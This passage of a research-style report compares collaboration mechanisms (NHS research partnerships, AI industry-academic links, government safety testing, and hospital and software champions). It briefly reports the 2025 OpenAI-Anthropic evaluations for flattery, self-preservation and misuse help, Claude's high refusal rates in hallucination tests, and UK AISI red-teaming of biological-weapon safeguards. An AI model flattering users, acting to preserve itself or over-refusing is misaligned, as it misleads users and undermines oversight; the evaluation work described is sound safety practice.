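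### New boundaries inside the partnerships

Bringing people together can also create divisions. Kislov, Harvey and Walshe explained why in 2011 using the idea of a community of practice, a group of people who share a concern or a type of work and learn by doing it together over time. They develop their own routines, vocabulary and views of what counts as good evidence. Knowledge then moves easily within the group but tends not to spread beyond it.

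If a CLAHRC project that brings together researchers, nurses and managers goes well, they become a community of practice. But their shared habits may then separate them from their colleagues at the university and the hospital, whom the project was supposed to connect. Likewise, a broker who becomes a full member of one group may find it harder to keep a place in the other. A safety researcher who settles into an AI product team could lose touch with the safety group.

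Later studies in Greater Manchester only partly support that theoretical prediction. *Managing boundaries in primary care service improvement* examined a kidney-disease programme in 19 general practices that had chosen to take part. According to the 2018 review, doctors, nurses and managers who had long worked in the same practice shared knowledge well across their professions. The strongest barriers were between practices, which competed with each other and had strong identities. Closeness within a group did coexist with distance from outsiders, but the barriers between practices had historical causes, so the CLAHRC probably didn't create them.

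A 2014 study of the same CLAHRC, also summarised in the review, drew on 45 participants and 69 hours of observation. The CLAHRC's research and implementation staff had conflicting goals and different attitudes to evidence from the start. The CLAHRC kept this division by putting them in separate strands, which prevented open conflict but also removed the need to work out their differences. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues similarly concluded that the structures in their three cases emphasised professional divisions and did little to connect people.

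### What happened to knowledge brokers

Rycroft-Malone and colleagues saw that the most visible investment in implementation was in posts for people who worked across boundaries. When credible people held them, the posts led to joint work and had some direct effects on services. This is among the better evidence that a formal role can change how people interact, but the results depended on who held the post.

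Brokers needed enough seniority to change a service, but CLAHRCs struggled to appoint people at that level. Professional authority could also get in the way. Kislov and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which clinicians seconded as brokers coped with the difficulties of the role by handing some of the brokering to managers and other clinicians, conforming to local ways of working and doing tasks themselves. Doing the work for a clinic may help it meet a target, but its staff learn less about using research on their own.

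The jobs were also insecure. One study in the review followed seven full-time brokers through interviews and 118 hours of observation, and found that professional boundaries, organisational norms and the lack of a career path made the role difficult to sustain. Another, which interviewed 17 first-time brokers and five mentors, found that the role had benefits at several levels but that organisations gave it little support or recognition.

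A study with 88 participants compared the Greater Manchester CLAHRC in 2009–2010 and 2012–2013. As brokers gained legitimacy, they gradually became managers and did less hands-on brokering. Some groups, including academic researchers, ended up excluded from the work of connecting research and practice. This study comes closer than the kidney-disease study to showing a new boundary forming inside a partnership.

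Much less is known about what happened after posts ended. An evaluation of a secondment scheme in South Yorkshire included interviews with 14 clinical and academic staff. The academics reported considerable personal development, but there was no evidence that the secondments led to further involvement in research. The review describes no study of how many of a broker's contacts lasted after the post ended.

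### Publications, service targets and status

Researchers and NHS managers answered to different people. One researcher told Oborn and colleagues that 90% of the team's effort had gone into getting its findings published. Universities had a strong reason to want publications because the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, informs how the government distributes about £2 billion a year. Work tailored to one local service can be hard to publish, so a researcher who spent a month helping a clinic might have little to publish from it.

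NHS managers had services to run and needed answers faster than researchers could supply them. A manager who released a nurse to work as a broker had to cover that nurse's normal duties, and urgent problems often pulled brokers back to their old jobs. Rycroft-Malone and colleagues found that people on both sides asked what they would gain from taking part, and varied widely in how much they engaged.

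Rycroft-Malone and colleagues linked more distributed leadership to greater potential for engagement. How leaders defined a role could also affect whether high-status professionals accepted it. In one study, researchers interviewed 62 doctors in north-west London at the start and end of projects that gave them a combined medical and managerial role. Some accepted the role easily, while others feared for their professional autonomy. Many of those who first resisted accepted it once they could see it as clinical leadership.

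It is hard to say which of these influences mattered most, because none of the evaluations compared CLAHRCs that had similar leaders but different rewards, and much of the evidence on incentives comes from people explaining their own behaviour. Their accounts are consistent, though. Staff may have wanted to collaborate, but their employers mostly rewarded them for other things.

### Were five years too short?

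In one evaluation, CLAHRC members said that five years was too short to embed their approach and change the norms of the health service. That is plausible, given that one interviewee in Rycroft-Malone and colleagues' study needed about a year just to build clinical relationships. *CLAHRCs in practice* adds that the CLAHRCs lacked the remit and resources to transform services by themselves.

The REF offers a partial test because, since 2014, it has also assessed the impact of research outside universities. Impact counted for 20% of the assessment in 2014, based mostly on case studies that universities submitted, and 25% in 2021, based entirely on them. Bangar and colleagues found 53 case studies linked to a CLAHRC or ARC, 17 from 2014 and 36 from 2021. On average, the first impact came just over ten years after the research began.

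Some very slow cases raise that average, so it supports the members' defence less than it seems to. In 43% of the case studies, the gap was four years or less, which would fit within one funding round. The figures also measure how long research takes to have an effect, not how long people take to form a working relationship. Some of the research may have begun before the CLAHRCs existed.

The rise from 17 to 36 is not strong evidence of growing influence either. By 2021 there had been more partnerships, and the assessment covered a longer period. Universities also had to name their funders, which made links easier to find. In addition, universities write the case studies and choose successful examples.

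Even so, some case studies describe important changes. The South Yorkshire CLAHRC funded and evaluated a pilot of screening newborn babies for five additional metabolic conditions, and the UK then added four of them to its national programme. In south-west England, the Peninsula CLAHRC led early work to introduce tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces deaths from bleeding after serious injury. Nationally, the share of patients who received it rose from 1% in 2010 to 85% in 2016. But the NHS also made the drug part of a scheme that pays hospitals extra for good trauma care, and the case study cannot show how much of the rise was due to the CLAHRC's work rather than the payment.

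A better test of the defence would follow the same working relationships through several funding rounds, which no evaluation seems to have done. *When Health Systems Consider Research to Be Beyond the Scope of Healthcare*, a commentary on similar Australian centres, reports that a later review of British and Australian partnerships again focused on matters such as structures, leadership and workforce development.

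The partnerships have also kept changing. Bristol Health Partners' *ARC West to end after 31 March 2026* (2026) announced that ARC West would close when its funding ended and that two of its research themes would move to a larger partnership across the south-west. Some working relationships will probably survive the move. But if these relationships take more than five years to mature, the NIHR has made that harder by redrawing the partnerships between funding rounds.

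## AI companies' funded links with universities and civil society

The English partnerships connected universities with a public health service, while AI companies have set up links with universities and with civil-society groups such as human-rights organisations. A company can simply fund outside work, or it can also share its staff, computers and unreleased models. The terms of the deal limit how much contact is possible, but establishing how much took place requires other evidence.

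Three university programmes have very different terms. IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a shared laboratory (MIT News, *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*). The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR) launched a research commons, which companies pay to join so their researchers can work on projects with Berkeley's students and professors. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon jointly funded university research on fairness in AI, under rules that NSF (2021) set out for applicants.

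| | MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab | BAIR Open Research Commons | Fairness in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2017 to 2026, then a successor | Launched in 2019 | First grants in 2020; now archived |
| Money | $240 million planned by IBM over ten years | Membership fees from companies | About $10 million each from NSF and Amazon over three years |
| Choice of projects | Joint call for proposals; one chair from each side | Students lead the design and their departments approve it | NSF alone |
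| Publication | Scientists publish their work | Open publication and code expected | Prompt publication required, with delays allowed for patents |
| Company staff | Work on joint projects | Work with students and professors | Advise if asked |

### Company staff on campus

David Cox, who directs the MIT laboratory for IBM, argues in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT* that a company can't just hand over money and expect a collaboration to succeed. He gives most of the credit to having IBM's researchers on campus, where students could spend time with them, and says the ten-year commitment helped people develop relationships. Members of the English partnerships similarly complained that five years was too short. Cox has a stake in the laboratory's reputation, but his explanation is plausible.

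MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* lists more than 210 projects involving over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers. The projects led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, and industry members used 54 of the laboratory's innovations.

People from both IBM and MIT were clearly involved, but the article count doesn't separate papers they wrote together from those that either side wrote alone. The laboratory also funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, but the totals don't show how many of them later joined IBM, or how many IBM researchers moved to universities. Cox left a Harvard professorship to run the laboratory, and he had done his PhD at MIT.

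Some of the contact would probably have happened without the laboratory. A year before it opened, IBM had already announced a multiyear collaboration with MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

On 29 April 2026, MIT and IBM announced a successor to their joint laboratory that will also study quantum computing (MIT, 2026). According to MIT, each of its three research areas has one leader from MIT and one from IBM, so the leaders at least have to deal with each other. IBM's decision to continue is better evidence of value than the English government's decision to renew its partnerships before the evaluations were finished, because IBM had nearly nine years of experience. But IBM may value the laboratory for recruitment, patents or prestige, none of which requires much joint work.

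At Berkeley, the joint projects were meant to bring company researchers into contact with academics. Facebook AI (2019) said that each project needed a "triangle" of a student, a professor and a company researcher. Facebook planned up to eight projects a year for five years. BAIR said that, at launch, the companies and the university had committed funding for over twenty projects across all members. Its new building had desks for visitors, including company researchers. Microsoft Research, another member, supported PhD students on the joint projects and provided computing resources.

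It is less clear who decided what the triangles would study. BAIR said students would lead the design, while Facebook assigned a committee of its own scientists to identify projects. Both could be true if the committee chose among topics and students then designed the studies. Students would then have had a lot of freedom within a topic but little chance of getting Facebook to support one the committee disliked.

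BAIR acknowledged the selection effect, saying that individual researchers were already collaborating across the university and the companies and that it had designed the commons to "enhance and streamline" this. Jitendra Malik, who announced the partnership, was both a research director at Facebook AI and a founding director of BAIR. A Facebook researcher who praised the partnership had done her doctorate there. The commons may have made such collaborations easier and more frequent, but it built on existing relationships.

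### Amazon's money at arm's length

Amazon had much less contact with the researchers it funded, by design. Henry Kautz, the NSF official whose division ran the programme, told Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that only NSF selected the winners. Amazon could not watch the review process. Its employees could not join a proposal as Amazon staff, although those whose main job was at a university could apply as university researchers.

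Once a project had started, Amazon researchers could advise on it if the grantees asked, or if NSF asked and the grantees agreed. The grantees were free to ignore the advice. Amazon could also host students as interns, and NSF planned up to two meetings a year between project leaders and people from government and industry.

Amazon could require reports, calls and site visits too, but NSF told grantees not to share anything with Amazon that they didn't intend to make public. That rule protected the research from interference, but it also kept researchers from showing half-finished results to Amazon engineers who could explain why the real system works differently. Applicants had to describe how they would test their ideas in real systems, though not necessarily Amazon's.

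The rules show only what Amazon's staff were allowed to do. The 2021 competition offered 10 to 12 grants of $600,000 to $1 million each. Amazon Science reported that 13 projects in the last round would share up to $9.5 million. To judge the contact between Amazon and these teams, we would need to know how many teams asked Amazon for advice, how many students became interns, and whether anyone at Amazon changed a product as a result. NSF now lists the programme as an archived funding opportunity.

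A grant programme of this type can be worth funding even if nobody from the company talks to a grantee, because the research may be useful to everyone. Without that contact, though, it would hardly be a collaboration between Amazon and universities. A company that ran its own safety fellowship and gave each fellow a staff mentor would almost guarantee contact, but it would also choose the fellows and could steer their topics.

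### Would a count of joint papers settle it?

An evaluator could count papers with authors from both a company and a university before and after a programme begins. A rise would show more joint publishing, but not that the funding caused it.

One reason is the selection effect that BAIR acknowledged. Another is that researchers change jobs and often finish papers with former colleagues. People with two employers also complicate the count. A paper by Malik and one of his Berkeley students could appear as a link between Facebook and Berkeley even if no one else at Facebook knew about it.

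The number of joint papers may also be rising outside the programme. In a hypothetical case, a university and a member company publish 30 papers together in the year before a programme and 50 in a later year. If the university's joint papers with similar companies outside the programme rose from 30 to 45 over the same period, the programme probably added closer to five papers than 20.

NSF's reviewers rated every proposal. A researcher with access to the ratings could therefore make the comparison that was missing at C-DIAS, by checking whether applicants who narrowly won funding later published more with Amazon staff than applicants who narrowly missed it.

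Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed co-authorship data on AI safety and ethics cited here, but they sorted authors by subject, not by employer. They found that 83.1% of ties joined authors in the same category. This does not show whether company funding works, but it is relevant to whom a company reaches when it funds one field or the other.

The published figure of 83% for ties within a field seems to be based on only two categories of author. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' ties were with other ethics authors. These percentages imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each tie between the fields. The overall share is then (2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1), or 83%, which matches the published figure. But 2,328 of the network's 4,564 authors were "mixed", meaning that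 their papers used keywords from both fields. The calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one field, and either choice could hide much of the contact between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the share was still 52.9% when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors, and only a little from the divide itself. Their evidence on the distance between the fields is stronger, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

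The categories are disputed too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's data. It agreed with 81.1% of their ethics labels but only 27.3% of their safety labels, and classed most of the other "safety" papers as reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability, so neither classification is simply wrong. But part of the gap they measured may be between ethics researchers and machine-learning researchers in general. A company that wanted to bring its safety team closer to ethicists could therefore learn fairly little from that measurement about the gap between those two groups.

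### Partnership on AI

VentureBeat (2020) reported that large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups. Joint papers would be a poor test of a membership body like this, because it exists to get organisations talking and perhaps to change what they do.

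The Partnership meets two of Guston and colleagues' three criteria for a boundary organisation fairly well. Its members came from both sides, and its own staff mediated between them. It also produced objects that both sides could use, such as a guide to facial recognition and a contest to detect fake videos.

The case is weaker on the third criterion, that the organisation must be separately accountable to each side. A majority of the membership does not by itself give civil-society groups power over the Partnership. They would need something like the High Plains committees' influence over hiring and firing, such as a say over the director's job. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so a group's supporters could not easily tell what it had achieved there.

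Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said it had learned from its peers and valued meeting them, but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It also said it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

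Access Now's second reason was a disagreement about aims. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while the Partnership had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition. When Access Now joined, it had already said that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. The Partnership sought consensus among vendors and their critics, so it was always unlikely to endorse a ban.

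Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said that companies had already made some incremental choices because of their involvement. Her examples were Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the fake-video contest, and work on fairness that had influenced companies she declined to name.

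The contest is evidence of joint work, but it doesn't show that either company changed a product. Outsiders can't check the fairness example because they don't know which companies to ask. The secrecy may be justified, since companies will probably discuss their problems more openly if nobody publishes the details, but it also means the Partnership can't prove its best successes.

Access Now's account is also only one member's view. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported bans on facial recognition, and all three were still members when Access Now left. They may have seen benefits that Access Now didn't, or thought that staying did them little harm.

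Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to facial-recognition sales to US police in June 2020, while both were members of the Partnership on AI. Facial recognition was the subject Access Now cared about most. But the halts came during the largest protests in US history, and the Partnership had not asked for them, so public pressure explains them much better than membership does.

The month after Access Now resigned, the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems have caused harm or could have caused it. The database gives companies and their critics a shared record to use in arguments, but it doesn't require developers to change anything. Finlay (2021), in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, presented community as the need the organisation had worked to meet since its founding. Access Now had accepted that the Partnership brought people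 together, but objected to what the companies did afterwards.

### Two exchanges in 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models. They are direct competitors, and neither was funding the other. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings on 27 August.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as flattering users, acting to preserve themselves and helping people cause harm. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI tested two Claude models through the interface available to any customer. Both companies did relax some external safeguards for the exercise. The exercise needed some coordination but little daily contact, because each company could run its tests alone.

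According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of whether they made things up. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks involving external tools.

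OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged information through these tests, but it is harder to show that the exchange changed a decision. OpenAI (2025) noted that it had since launched GPT-5, which produced substantially less flattery and fewer false statements. These improvements would probably have happened without Anthropic, because OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the problems and GPT-5 came out only a few months after the two companies agreed to the tests.

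OpenAI went much further in its work with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes who met, how often, and what the company did afterwards.

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI and AISI staff met about once a week while AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. The testers looked for weaknesses, OpenAI's technical teams strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to AISI's findings. This is joint work by the standard of the first section, because each side chose its next step based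 on what the other had just done.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of the systems that screen for dangerous content. CAISI separately tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

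Contact led to change unusually directly in these cases, with an outsider reporting a specific flaw and the company correcting it. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same flaws later, but the reports at least led to earlier fixes. AISI's contribution to the overall improvement in the safeguards is harder to determine. AISI judged them substantially stronger by the end, but OpenAI had also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

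Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Both governments supported its account in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for specifics. An independent list of the reports, with the date and outcome of each, would be much stronger evidence.

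It probably helped that the testers had skills OpenAI wanted, could see the systems they were testing, and sent their reports to people who could fix the problems. It probably also helped that OpenAI was about to release the products, which gave it a reason to act quickly. The Fairness in AI programme had few of these features. Its grantees were doing longer-term research, and no one at Amazon was waiting for their results.

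### Capture and access

Critics worry that such links lead to capture, in which outsiders who are supposed to study or challenge a company come to serve its interests. This can happen without anyone issuing instructions, because researchers who rely on a company for money, computing power or future jobs may avoid questions that would embarrass it or gradually come to share its view of which problems matter.

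The university programmes have some of the conditions for capture. Facebook's committee chose the projects it would support at Berkeley. Kautz thought students on the Fairness in AI projects might hear about jobs through Amazon. Cox recalled an MIT professor who liked working with IBM because it drove him towards interesting problems. Cox meant this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but a critic could cite it as an example of capture.

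None of this shows that a company changed anyone's findings. Testing for that would again require a comparison with similar researchers who never took company money. Membership bodies carry a related risk that a company will cite its civil-society partners as a sign of responsibility while ignoring what they say. Access Now's resignation removed it from the partners that companies could cite.

The main counterargument is that outsiders can't study some systems without the company's help. Cox says that even when he was a professor, industry was coming to dominate AI because of the resources the research required. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, as necessary for its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says this access let the institute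 find failures that would otherwise have been much harder to discover.

This argument is stronger for unreleased models and internal safeguards than for models already on the market, which OpenAI and Anthropic could largely test from outside. A researcher who wants to know whether a public chatbot treats two groups of people differently may not need a company partner.

Much of the worry about capture concerns money, but the argument also applies to access. AISI is part of the UK government and does not need OpenAI's money to pay its testers, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI gave access voluntarily, and a company that disliked the findings could stop providing it. A written agreement could reduce this risk by fixing the period of access and the right to publish before anyone knows the results. NSF and Amazon settled their rules on selection and publication in advance, which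 suggests that companies will sometimes accept such limits, at least when outsiders are not asking to see their unreleased systems.

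## Champions in hospitals and software teams

A champion already belongs to the team that is supposed to change, unlike the outsiders in the previous section, who needed a company's permission to see its systems. Champions have been studied most in hospitals, which have used them since at least the 1990s to introduce anything from email to hand-washing rules. Software companies use security champions for similar reasons but have much less research to guide them.

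### What a clinical champion does

*Inside help* (Miech, Rattray and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 199 articles on champions in health care, published between 1980 and 2016. The champions' activities included making posters and stickers, training colleagues one to one, persuading them with data, dealing with problems as they came up and presenting a business case to senior managers.

For example, a nurse might promote a new checklist for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one week she might show two new colleagues how to use it, ask a doctor why he hadn't acted on a positive result, count how many patients the ward had screened, and tell the committee that designed the checklist about a confusing question. She would fit most of this around her usual duties.

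Only the conversations with the doctor and the committee cross a boundary between groups. A champion could get every nurse on the ward to use the checklist without those conversations, so wider use of a practice is weak evidence that different groups are in contact.

It is also hard to know whether two studies of champions describe the same job. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* lists ten labels for people in such roles, including knowledge broker, facilitator, opinion leader and embedded researcher, and notes that people sometimes use them interchangeably.

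### Comparing hospitals with and without champions

Most studies look at champions as one part of a larger programme. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviews 35 quantitative studies that assessed the champions' own contribution, selected from 2,090 articles read in full.

They called champions effective for an outcome if at least 60% of the studies of that outcome found a statistically significant benefit.

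| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed results | No effect | Worse with champions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff attitudes and knowledge | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff use of a practice or technology | 17 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Adoption by a whole organisation | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patients' health or experience | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Champions exceeded the 60% threshold only for adoption by whole organisations. An AI company might therefore expect champions to help more with getting a safety process officially adopted than with getting engineers to use it. However, seven studies is a small sample, and the method gives small, imprecise studies the same weight as large ones.

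The study designs are a bigger problem. In 24 of the 35 studies, researchers surveyed hospitals or staff at a single point in time, and in 25 they recorded little more than whether people thought there was a champion. A well-run hospital may be more likely both to have a champion and to adopt new practices. People whose project went well may also be more likely to say that somebody championed it.

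The only cluster trial (a trial that randomises whole sites) among the 35 tested whether feedback from electronic records led staff at 19 Oregon clinics to refer more smokers to a telephone service that helps people quit. The odds of a referral were 3.4 times as high in clinics with a champion. But the researchers randomised only the feedback. They asked each clinic whether it had a champion, so selection could still explain the difference.

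The evidence on patients may be even weaker than it appears in the table. One of the three positive studies covered deaths within 30 days of a heart attack at 533 US hospitals. The death rate was highest, at 16.2%, where the only champions were nurses. It was an estimated 0.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with no champion, and 0.9 points lower in those with both physician and nurse champions. Santos and colleagues counted this result as a benefit, but the death rate in hospitals with both types of champion was only about 0.2 points lower than in hospitals with none.

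Nurse champions are unlikely to have caused extra deaths. More plausibly, some hospitals had only a nurse as champion because the doctors weren't interested. If so, the choice of champion partly reflects the hospital's culture, and appointing someone new would not necessarily change that culture.

In all three studies that measured both practice and patient outcomes, sites with champions did better on practice, but patients' results were not significantly better. None of the 35 studies assessed whether the people whom champions were meant to help found the champions' activities useful, or whether staff had enough contact with a champion for an effect to be likely.

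### Trials that assigned champions at random

Of the 199 articles that Miech and colleagues reviewed, only four described studies that randomly allocated champions. The largest took place in 180 British neonatal units. Every unit received a report, slides and a position statement about very premature babies. In 87 units chosen at random, the researchers also recruited and trained volunteer clinicians as champions.

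Babies in the units with champions were 0.29°C warmer on average when they reached intensive care. Staff there were 27% more likely to wrap the baby's body in a plastic bag at birth to keep it warm. They were an estimated 30% more likely to give a drug for the lungs in the labour ward and 18% more likely to have an ideal resuscitation team present, but these two differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

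All four estimates favoured the champions, but Miech and colleagues call the results mixed because only two of the differences were significant. The two that missed significance were about as large as the significant increase in the use of plastic bags, so a modest benefit on all four measures seems a more natural reading.

In a study of 46 work units at one Canadian hospital, half the units were assigned champions to promote influenza vaccination. In those units, 52% of staff were vaccinated, compared with 41% in the others. This is a decent effect for an inexpensive measure. But safety champions usually want colleagues to change how they work every day, which is a bigger request than a vaccination that takes a few minutes once a year.

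An Australian trial in eight care homes measured how well staff recognised depression in elderly residents. Three homes received training, a screening procedure and a champion, while three others received nothing. Staff in the homes with champions correctly identified 87% of the depressed residents, compared with 43% in the homes that received nothing. But they correctly identified only 28% of the residents who were not depressed, compared with 91%.

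Suppose a home has 100 residents, of whom 30 are depressed. At these rates, staff with a champion would report about 76 residents as depressed, and 26 of them would be. Staff without one would report about 19, and 13 of them would be. Staff with a champion would therefore find twice as many real cases, but raise about 50 false alarms instead of six. An AI company that judged its champions by the number of concerns they raised would overlook the false alarms. The trial also can't separate the champion's effect from that of the screening procedure, because both were introduced at the same time.

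The fourth trial tested a programme to make children more active in ten Canadian schools, comparing teachers who acted as champions with external facilitators. In the second phase, children got 138 minutes of activity a week in schools with a champion, 155 in schools with a facilitator and 91 in schools that carried on as usual. The difference between champion and facilitator schools was not statistically significant, but with so few schools the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

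Miech and colleagues conclude from all 199 articles that champions are "necessary but not sufficient" for success. The claim that champions are not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that they are necessary is not, because it would require evidence that projects without them fail. In the school trial, an outsider did at least about as well as a champion.

### Local opinion leaders

Related trials test local opinion leaders, people whose colleagues already respect and follow them. *Professional medical education approaches* describes them as people whom colleagues nominate as "educationally influential". Researchers can find them by asking staff to name colleagues whose advice they value, or to say how often others come to them for advice. Grimshaw, Eccles and colleagues (2006), in *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings*, tried both methods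 on doctors, nurses and practice managers in Scotland.

In 2019, Flodgren and colleagues reviewed trials of opinion leaders for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. According to *Changing hearts and minds*, their review covered 24 studies with 3,005 health professionals and 29,167 patients. They concluded that opinion leaders, alone or with other measures, probably make professionals more likely to follow recommended practice, but that the effect varies a lot and the benefit to patients is uncertain.

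*Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports that, in an earlier edition of the Cochrane review with 18 studies, opinion leaders raised compliance by a median of 12 percentage points. A rise of that size would take the share of a hospital's doctors following a guideline from 50% to 62%, for example. But the results ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72, so the median is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

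Compliance is also a different outcome from contact between units. A surgeon who started following a guideline after hearing a respected colleague mention it once would count as a success in these trials, even without ever speaking to anyone outside the department.

Opinion leaders also differ from appointed champions in that they have influence before the programme starts. A champion may have only a title and a task, and being appointed doesn't earn colleagues' respect. A company could ask its engineers whose technical judgement they trust and invite those people to be champions, though the most trusted engineers are often the busiest.

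The trials don't fully separate opinion leaders from appointed champions. *Changing hearts and minds* points out that opinion leaders influence people informally by definition, yet in many trials they ran teaching sessions, sent out materials and joined task forces. An appointed champion might do the same things. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect came from the leaders' standing and how much from the teaching.

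### Do champions bring professions together?

Some hospitals use champions to get different professions to work together. *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, a review of research up to February 2025, found 41 articles on this. Most were qualitative studies of a single site. They included little detail about how champions were trained or what they did, and collaboration was often a minor part of a broader project.

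A small study in the review by Santos and colleagues tests this more directly, if roughly. A US hospital appointed six nurses, two for each shift, as sepsis champions in its intensive care unit for four weeks. Nurses became much more likely to follow the screening procedure, but the rate at which physicians started the sepsis protocol for patients with severe sepsis did not change significantly.

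The champions seem to have influenced their own profession but not the one that had to act on its findings. This was a before-and-after study of 120 patients with no comparison group, and four weeks is short. Even so, the same thing could easily happen in an AI company, where a champion might get engineers to run more safety tests without changing what the managers who decide on releases do with the results.

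### How security champions work

In the usual security-champion programme, a central security team recruits one developer from each product team, trains them and meets them regularly as a group. Some companies reserve part of the champion's week for the role. The champion answers simple questions, looks out for risky designs and calls in the central team for anything difficult.

Companies want champions partly because a central security team can't keep up with development. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, found that agile development, in which teams make small changes in quick succession, can move too fast for teams to fully include security. One interviewee trained developers as champions. In addition to these champions, his bank wanted each of its "tribes", or groups of teams, to have its own security architects.

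Another reason is that nobody may want responsibility for security. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) analysed practitioner webinars in which speakers described development teams that were unwilling to take on security, and confusion about who was responsible for it. The speakers recommended mixed teams and champions to improve communication between developers and security staff. These recommendations are the opinions of experienced people, who did not measure whether contact increased.

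The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), an industry survey, records which security activities participating firms carry out. It shows what security programmes have in common, but it can't show that champions improve security. Firms choose to take part, and those that do probably care about security more than most. Firms with champions may also have larger budgets and more specialists. BSIMM also counts having champions as one of its activities, so a firm with champions scores higher even if the champions achieve nothing.

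Comparing similar teams with and without champions, as described in the first section, would give better evidence. Code repositories would make this fairly easy because they record every change to a program and often the discussion around it. Researchers could check whether developers other than the champion started asking security staff for reviews, and how quickly teams fixed known flaws. A count of flaws alone would be misleading, since a good champion may find more of them at first.

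### Champions who question the rules

Many companies look for champions who know the security policy and will encourage others to follow it. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, argue that this approach overlooks some of the most useful people. They analysed 608 survey responses from employees of one large company, most of whom worked in areas such as sales and operations. The survey described awkward situations based on interviews with staff, such as needing to send data to a client when the secure system wasn't working, and asked employees what they would do.

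Becker and colleagues sorted responses into four types. Hierarchists rely on official systems and rules, Individualists find their own solutions, Egalitarians turn to their group, and Fatalists feel that what they do makes little difference. The researchers also rated how well people understood and supported security.

Hierarchists are closest to the usual idea of a champion, but only 25% of them added a comment to their survey answers, compared with 43% of Individualists. The comments often explained why a rule didn't work. One employee in operations wrote that teams shared logins to some systems because individual logins might not work. A champion might have helped that team by reporting the faulty logins to the security department, but simply repeating the rule against sharing would not have helped.

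The mix of types also varied between divisions. Hierarchists made up about 63% of participants in sales and services, compared with 40% across the company. In operations, 55% of those with the strongest security attitudes were Fatalists, who may have understood the risks but thought security was somebody else's job. Becker and colleagues conclude that a company needs different champions in different places, including some who challenge policy.

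This argument is sensible, but the survey didn't test it. The study included no champions, each person answered only three or four scenario questions, and what people say they would do can differ from what they do. A champion who questions everything might also lose the central team's trust.

The point about direction is probably the most useful for an AI company. If champions only pass on the safety team's instructions, information flows one way. The first section's standard requires them to change the safety team's decisions too, for example by showing that a required test takes two days and catches nothing. They can do that only if the safety team is willing to change its rules.

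### Training without a change in routine

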